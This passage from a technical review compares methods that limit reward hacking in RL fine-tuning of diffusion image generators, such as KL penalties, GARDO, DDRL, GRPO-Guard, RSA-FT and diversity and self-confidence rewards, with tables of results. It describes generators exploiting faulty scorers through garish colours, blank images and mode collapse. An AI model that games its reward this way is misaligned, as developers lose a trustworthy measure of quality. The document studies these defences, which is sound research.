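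Tong and colleagues' GenEval runs allow a fairer comparison, because all three ended with nearly the same reward, between 0.967 and 0.973. DeQA, which measures image quality, was 3.40 with branching, 3.86 with Flow-GRPO and 3.98 with TurningPoint-GRPO. Branching and TurningPoint-GRPO both assign credit more finely than Flow-GRPO, but branching reduced image quality more than Flow-GRPO did, while TurningPoint-GRPO reduced it slightly less. The branching run left out TempFlow-GRPO's weights, which might have changed its result.

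TreeGRPO didn't prevent the usual loss of faithfulness to the prompt. Training on HPS-v2.1 lowered the CLIP score from 0.400 to 0.370, compared with 0.377 for DanceGRPO.

The evidence for faster training is therefore much stronger than the evidence for less reward hacking. All these measurements come from automated scorers, including DeQA, which did no better than chance at detecting warped objects in Hong and colleagues' test. A better experiment would stop training with each method at the same reward and have people compare the images.

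## What keeps the generator from exploiting the reward during training?

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty on drift from the original generator. Others change the reward, add a reward for variety, or use no outside reward model.

### What the KL penalty buys and costs

If training with a KL penalty ran to its ideal end, the generator would produce an image $x$ with probability

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

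where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. Suppose a prompt asks for a street with a shop sign. The original generator draws a whole street nine times as often as a close-up of the sign, but the close-up earns 0.1 more because its letters are easier to read. With $\beta = 0.1$, the close-up's odds rise by a factor of $e^1$, or 2.7, so streets remain 3.3 times as common. With $\beta = 0.02$ the factor is $e^5$, or 148, and close-ups become 16 times as common as streets.

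The same factor applies to real improvements. If the original generator almost never draws ten objects correctly, a strong penalty keeps correct drawings rare even though they deserve their higher reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured this cost by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects and then testing it on ten and eleven. All the trained versions had 2,000 training steps:

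| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL coefficient 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL coefficient 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The penalty lowers scores partly because it slows training. *Flow-GRPO*'s long GenEval run reached 0.95 with a penalty, so developers who can train for longer may lose less than a comparison at 2,000 steps suggests.

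*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes the generator for departing from the original model with classifier-free guidance, because a penalty based on the unguided model would pull the generator towards that model's worse images. It also weakens the penalty for images with low rewards, which need the largest corrections, and strengthens it for images with high rewards, where exploitation is more likely.

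### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO applies the penalty to about a tenth of the images. It looks for images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. With $w$ for the share of the batch that an image outscores, the measure of suspicion is

$$U(x) = w\big(R(x)\big) - \tfrac12\Big[w\big(R_{\mathrm{aes}}(x)\big) + w\big(R_{\mathrm{IR}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

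Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 40% on ImageReward. The last two average 35%, so $U$ is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and the image probably gets the penalty. If it instead beats 90% on the aesthetic score and 80% on ImageReward, $U$ is only 0.10, and training can raise the image's probability freely. The share of images penalised starts at 10% and grows or shrinks by a tenth when the average $U$ leaves its recent range.

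GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 steps at the latest. This stops an outdated reference from holding back progress, but it removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift in total. If the generator gradually learns to exploit the reward, and does so slowly enough, the exploit becomes part of the next reference model.

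In the GenEval experiment, every run again had 2,000 steps. HPSv3 was not part of the reward or the gate, and the variety score is the average distance between images for the same prompt:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the group's standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
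| The same, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation barely helped, so magnified noise was not the main cause of the damage here. GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and kept most of the HPSv3 score, though that score still ended below the original. He et al. also report higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores, but GARDO uses those two models to choose which images to penalise, so these scores are not independent checks.

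The ordinary penalty may look worse in this table than it should. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the reward's effect five times as strong but leaves the penalty unchanged. A coefficient of 0.01 without that division is therefore equivalent to 0.05 with it, which is a strong penalty.

The gate depends on scorers that can detect the exploit. An aesthetic score is likely to drop when a generator trained on text accuracy stops drawing backgrounds. It is less likely to drop when a generator trained on HPSv2 learns to use strong colours, because both scorers may rate such colours highly. As a control, He and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of text accuracy and the same two scorers. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with the gate, so using the extra scorers only to decide where the penalty applies has some benefit.

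### Anchoring the generator to data

The usual KL penalty compares the generator with the old model, called the reference model, on noisy images that the generator produces. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that this makes the penalty unreliable. As training changes the generator, its noisy images become unlike those the reference model learned from, so the reference model's predictions may be poor. In one video experiment with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, ten times their usual value, the KL divergence stayed level while noisy textures spread over the picture.

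Their method, DDRL, measures the divergence in the other direction, on images from a dataset. The difference is easy to see in a generator that should draw two styles equally often:

| Share of the two styles | Usual divergence | Reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

As the generator stops producing the second style, the usual divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, hardly increases, because it is measured on the generator's own images and almost none of them are in that style. The reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, keeps growing.

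In practice this means adding the ordinary pretraining loss to reinforcement learning. The training program takes an image from the dataset, adds noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tilde x_t$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2 - A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c), \qquad A = \frac{r-\mathrm{mean}}{\beta\,\mathrm{std}} .$$

The first term keeps the generator good at denoising the data, and the second raises the probability of rollouts with high rewards. ReFL already mixed its reward with some of the pretraining loss in 2023. Ye and colleagues also prove that their objective leads to the data's distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, the same form as the optimum under the usual penalty. But the proof depends on transforming the reward with an exponential function. Their implementation leaves out this transformation, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the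 method they tested.

DDRL's main experiments are on video, and they used about a million GPU hours. The image experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text reward, with images from the original generator as the dataset:

| Training | Text accuracy | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.566 | 0.321 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 1.03 |
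| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 1.14 |

DDRL scored about two points lower on text accuracy but avoided the drop in the other scores. The other two methods tended to produce simplified pictures with large captions in the middle.

The method doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory, but it does need suitable images. Images from the original generator are easy to make but preserve its faults. Real photographs could improve on the original, but they could also pull a generator meant for illustration towards photography. The basic version also doubles the number of network evaluations in the update. Another version reduces that number by computing the data loss only once per rollout, and Ye and colleagues call it equally effective. In their table, the reward for text-to-video generation stayed about level (0.636 against 0.627), but the reward for animating a given image fell from 0.180 to 0.143.

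When a trained model's pretraining loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs usually showed reward hacking, so a rise of that size can serve as a warning sign.

### Repairing the clipping

GRPO limits large updates by clipping the probability ratio $\rho$, but *GRPO-Guard* found that the upper limit, $1+\varepsilon$, doesn't work in flow-matching models. During *Flow-GRPO*'s training, the ratio never exceeded this limit at any denoising step, so clipping didn't limit updates in favour of high-scoring images.

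The cause lies in the Gaussian formula. Suppose an update moves the mean of a denoising step by $\Delta$, the step's noise has standard deviation $s$, and $w$ is the noise that the sampler drew. *Flow-GRPO*'s software averages the log probability over the $D$ numbers that make up the compressed image, which gives

$$\log\rho = \frac1D\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{s} - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

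The first term can be positive or negative, but the second is always negative. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 512 × 512-pixel image as 65,536 numbers. If each number's mean moves by 2% of $s$, in a direction unrelated to $w$, the second term contributes −0.0002, while the first varies by about 0.00008 around zero. Most ratios then lie between 0.9997 and 0.9999. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the ratio almost never reaches 1.0001, and about nine in ten ratios are below 0.9999.

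Training can therefore stop pushing the generator away from low-scoring images while still pushing it towards high-scoring ones, including those that exploit the reward. The effect varies by step because $s$ does. In *Flow-GRPO*, the last step was the only one where many ratios fell below the lower limit.

GRPO-Guard corrects the bias in the ratio, so that both limits take effect about equally often and at every step. The correction takes little computation and needs no additional scorer or data. In an experiment on the text reward, adding a KL penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard learned faster and kept a higher gold score, with or without the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because a lower learning rate also slows drift, and GRPO-Guard used a rate of 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while the baseline used 0.0003.

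Even with both limits working, a bias towards strong colours can still shape the generator through thousands of small, permitted steps.

### Changing the reward model

Limiting how far the generator drifts does not fix a faulty reward. Developers can add an artifact reward, veto known hacks, or replace scores with Pref-GRPO's win rates. They can also change the reward model itself.

Adv-GRPO keeps training the reward model along with the generator. The reward model acts as a discriminator, a network trained to tell reference images from generated ones, and gives higher rewards to images that resemble the references. Suppose oily skin raises the reward, and the generator starts producing more of it. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding the oily faces, but the discriminator's next update lowers their score because they appear among the generated images and not among the references.

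This assumes that the reference images are better than the generator's and that the discriminator learns differences that matter. A discriminator can separate the two sets by compression marks or a slight difference in sharpness, and the generator would then learn to imitate those. Since the scoring rule keeps changing, a rising reward also no longer measures progress from one week of training to the next.

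D2-Align leaves the reward model's weights alone and corrects its embedding, the list of numbers by which it represents an image or a prompt. A bias may correspond to a direction in this space, so that images further along it score higher whatever the prompt says. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the part of the embedding $e$ that lies along a bias direction $b$ of length 1:

$$e' = e - (e\cdot b)\,b .$$

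Suppose one image scores 0.30, with 0.12 coming from the bias direction, and another scores 0.27, with 0.04 coming from it. The correction lowers the scores to 0.18 and 0.23, which reverses their order. But the same direction may also carry something users want. If it represents glowing colours, removing it also makes the reward less able to recognise a good picture of a neon sign.

### Smoothing the reward's gradient

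The methods that use the reward model's gradient have a weakness of their own. A network's score can rise sharply after tiny changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes such changes on purpose to fool a classifier. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward among its close neighbours:

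$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is a small distance, set to 0.01 in the experiments, and is unrelated to GRPO's ratio. If one image scores 0.90 but has a neighbour that scores 0.40, while another scores 0.80 and has no neighbour below 0.78, the smoothed reward is higher for the second. The approximation finds a low-scoring neighbour by taking one step against the gradient. RSA-FT perturbs the generator's weights in the same way, then computes the update using both the perturbed image and the perturbed weights.

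Kim and Sim tracked a training run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. As the reward became sharper around the generated images, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But many things change steadily during one training run, so these correlations don't show that sharpness causes the decline.

The training results are more direct evidence. The reward was HPSv2 in both of these cases, and AlignProp and DRTune are two methods that use its gradient:

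| Generator and method | Score | Original | Trained | With RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | HPSv2.1 | 23.57 | 24.93 | 32.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | PickScore | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | HPSv2.1 | 30.48 | 31.31 | 31.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | PickScore | 22.40 | 22.33 | 22.41 |

In the AlignProp run, smoothing raised the training reward by seven points and also raised the outside score. It evidently improved optimisation, which is a larger effect than preventing hacking. On the newer generator, smoothing returned PickScore to its starting value.

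The weight perturbation needs an extra gradient computation through the generator at every update, so training takes considerably longer. Kim and Sim did not test GRPO, which never uses the reward's gradient, though they suggest that smoothing could extend to related algorithms.

Smoothing removes narrow peaks in the reward, but not a general bias towards saturated colours. If all slight variations of a garish picture also score highly, the lowest score nearby is still high.

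### Rewarding variety

A generator can also lose variety while each of its images looks fine. In this form of reward hacking, called preference mode collapse, outputs converge on a style that the reward model scores highly, like the nearly identical faces in *GRPO-Guard*'s PickScore run. A scorer that rates one image at a time can't penalise this, so some methods add a reward for variety.

GARDO does so by changing the advantages. DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, turns each image into a list of numbers, and $d_i$ is the cosine distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour in the group. The new advantage is

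$$A_i' = \begin{cases} d_i A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two images that each have an advantage of 1, with distances of 0.05 and 0.20, end up with advantages of 0.05 and 0.20, so the more unusual image counts four times as much. A malformed image with a negative advantage gains nothing from being different, which keeps the generator from producing odd images just because they are unusual.

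He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the advantage, but the printed formula mostly shrinks it because the distances are well below 1. In the original generator, two images for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer. Negative advantages would therefore dominate the update unless the software rescales the distances.

In the GenEval experiment, the weighting raised GARDO's variety score from 20.0 to 25.0 and its HPSv3 score from 8.61 to 9.27. The variety score uses the same DINOv3 distances that training rewarded, so the first increase is less impressive than it looks. The result also depends on the algorithm. When He and colleagues added GARDO to *DiffusionNFT*, variety was 14.6, higher than the 11.8 without any safeguard but still a third below the original 21.8.

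DiverseGRPO gives its bonus by cluster. It sorts the images for one prompt into groups of similar pictures, and those in small clusters get a larger bonus. Suppose eight portraits all score 0.80, and the bonus is 0.1 divided by the size of the cluster (a rule chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple):

| Cluster | Images | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face from the front | 5 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
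| Face in profile | 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Full figure | 1 | 0.90 | 2.33 |

The bonus leads training to make the full figure more likely and the frontal faces less likely, although they are equally good and all eight advantages would otherwise be zero. If the full figure were malformed and scored only 0.70, its reward would be 0.80, the lowest in the group, and its advantage would be −1.58. The size of the bonus determines how much quality the generator trades for variety. The clusters must also reflect differences that users care about. If they are based on background colour, the generator can earn the bonus by drawing the same face on eight differently coloured backgrounds.

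A more radical approach scores a whole set of images at once. Such distribution-wise rewards, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, can compare the statistics of many generated images with those of many reference images. A hundred copies of one excellent portrait would then score badly, because the reference set contains many different faces.

The experiments used SiT and EDM2, which generate images from a fixed list of categories, and did not test written prompts. A category such as "golden retriever" comes with hundreds of reference photographs, but a prompt for a giraffe in a red scarf beside a wooden fence may have none, so it isn't clear how its images should vary. Scoring images as a set also makes it harder to tell how much each one contributed to the score.

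### Using the generator's own confidence

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, do without an outside judge. Their method, SOLACE, adds noise to a finished image and measures how well the generator can identify that noise. For a finished image $z_0$, still in compressed form, and a noise sample $\epsilon$, the steps are

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat\epsilon = v_\theta(z_t,t,c) + z_0, \qquad S_t = -\log\big(\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2 + \delta\big),$$

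with a tiny constant $\delta$ to avoid the logarithm of zero. The error is an average over eight noise samples, which are the same for every image in the group, and the reward is the average of $S_t$ over several noise levels. If the error is 0.25 for one image and 0.20 for another, the values of $S_t$ are 1.39 and 1.61, and the second image gets the higher reward.

The reasoning is that pretraining taught the generator what real images with a given caption look like, so a picture that fits this knowledge should be easy for it to recover from noise. Kim and Cho found that the generator's confidence did rise when they improved its images by adding guidance and then more denoising steps.

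They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with SOLACE alone, and also applied it to generators that *Flow-GRPO*'s method had already trained on an outside reward:

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 22.34 | 0.84 |
| SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.67 | 22.41 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward | 0.95 | 0.65 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| GenEval reward, then SOLACE | 0.92 | 0.71 | 22.50 | 1.06 |
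| PickScore reward | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.26 |
| PickScore reward, then SOLACE | 0.77 | 0.70 | 22.73 | 1.07 |

Training on PickScore had made the generator worse at composition. SOLACE then raised its composition score to 0.77, above the original model's 0.65, but erased about two thirds of the gain in PickScore. That loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the trade-offs as mild.

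The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where text accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.65 and GenEval stayed at 0.66. When Kim and Cho tested their Stable Diffusion model at 1024 × 1024 pixels, GenEval and text accuracy still improved, but ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.00 and PickScore from 21.91 to 21.68.

SOLACE can correct the generator's accidental mistakes, such as a garbled letter in a word it usually spells correctly, but it can't supply knowledge the generator lacks. For example, if nearly all the watches in the pretraining images show ten past ten, a watch showing that time may be easy to recover from noise even when the prompt asks for half past four. Scoring each image together with its prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On a benchmark of rare combinations, training with SOLACE left the match between image and prompt unchanged (a CLIP score of 0.275). Developers also can't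 steer this reward towards a particular goal, such as better hands.

The generator can also exploit a reward based on its own confidence. Noise is easiest to identify on a blank surface, and in some runs the generator collapsed into blank or textureless images after a sudden rise in confidence. This happened when training covered more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, or when the rollouts were made without guidance. A KL penalty alone did not prevent it. Kim and Cho measure confidence with the model they are training, which gave higher text accuracy than a frozen copy (0.67 against 0.61), but each update can then also change how images are scored.

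### What people preferred

The safeguards rest on different assumptions, and only some of their developers asked people to judge the images:

| Safeguard | Main assumption | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The original model is a reliable guide, even on unfamiliar images | Lost to DDRL by 22.1 points in DDRL's image test |
| GARDO | The two extra scorers don't share the reward's faults | None |
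| DDRL | The dataset has the quality and variety that users want | About 9,600 votes on video, plus the image test |
| GRPO-Guard | Harm comes from updates that are too large | 100 pairs, against the same method without the repair |
| RSA-FT | The reward's faults are narrow peaks | 17 people, who preferred it 57% to 68% of the time |
| SOLACE | Images that are easy to recover from noise are better | 40 people and about 3,600 answers |

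People in SOLACE's study found its images more realistic and appealing than the original generator's in 59.0% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 50.6% on another, with ties counted separately. Kim and Sim consider their own study too small for firm conclusions.

DDRL's votes are the most informative because they show that people don't always prefer the output with the higher reward. In one video test, DanceGRPO raised the reward to 0.715 and DDRL only to 0.604, yet DDRL's share of the votes was 10.5 points higher. The voters in the video tests were fifteen researchers who didn't know which method had made each video. In the image test, DDRL led DanceGRPO by 53.0 points. The paper reports no vote comparing DDRL's images with the original generator's, so the image test shows that DDRL did less damage than the other methods, but not that it improved the images overall.

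Of these votes, only DDRL's comparison with the KL penalty tests one safeguard against another. In that comparison, Flow-GRPO had reached a slightly higher text accuracy (0.845 against DDRL's 0.823), and the extra optimisation may have caused some of its damage. *iADD* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods at the same reward. At a reward of 0.38, its method kept more variety than one with a KL penalty, and at equal variety it reached a higher reward. Both measurements were automatic.
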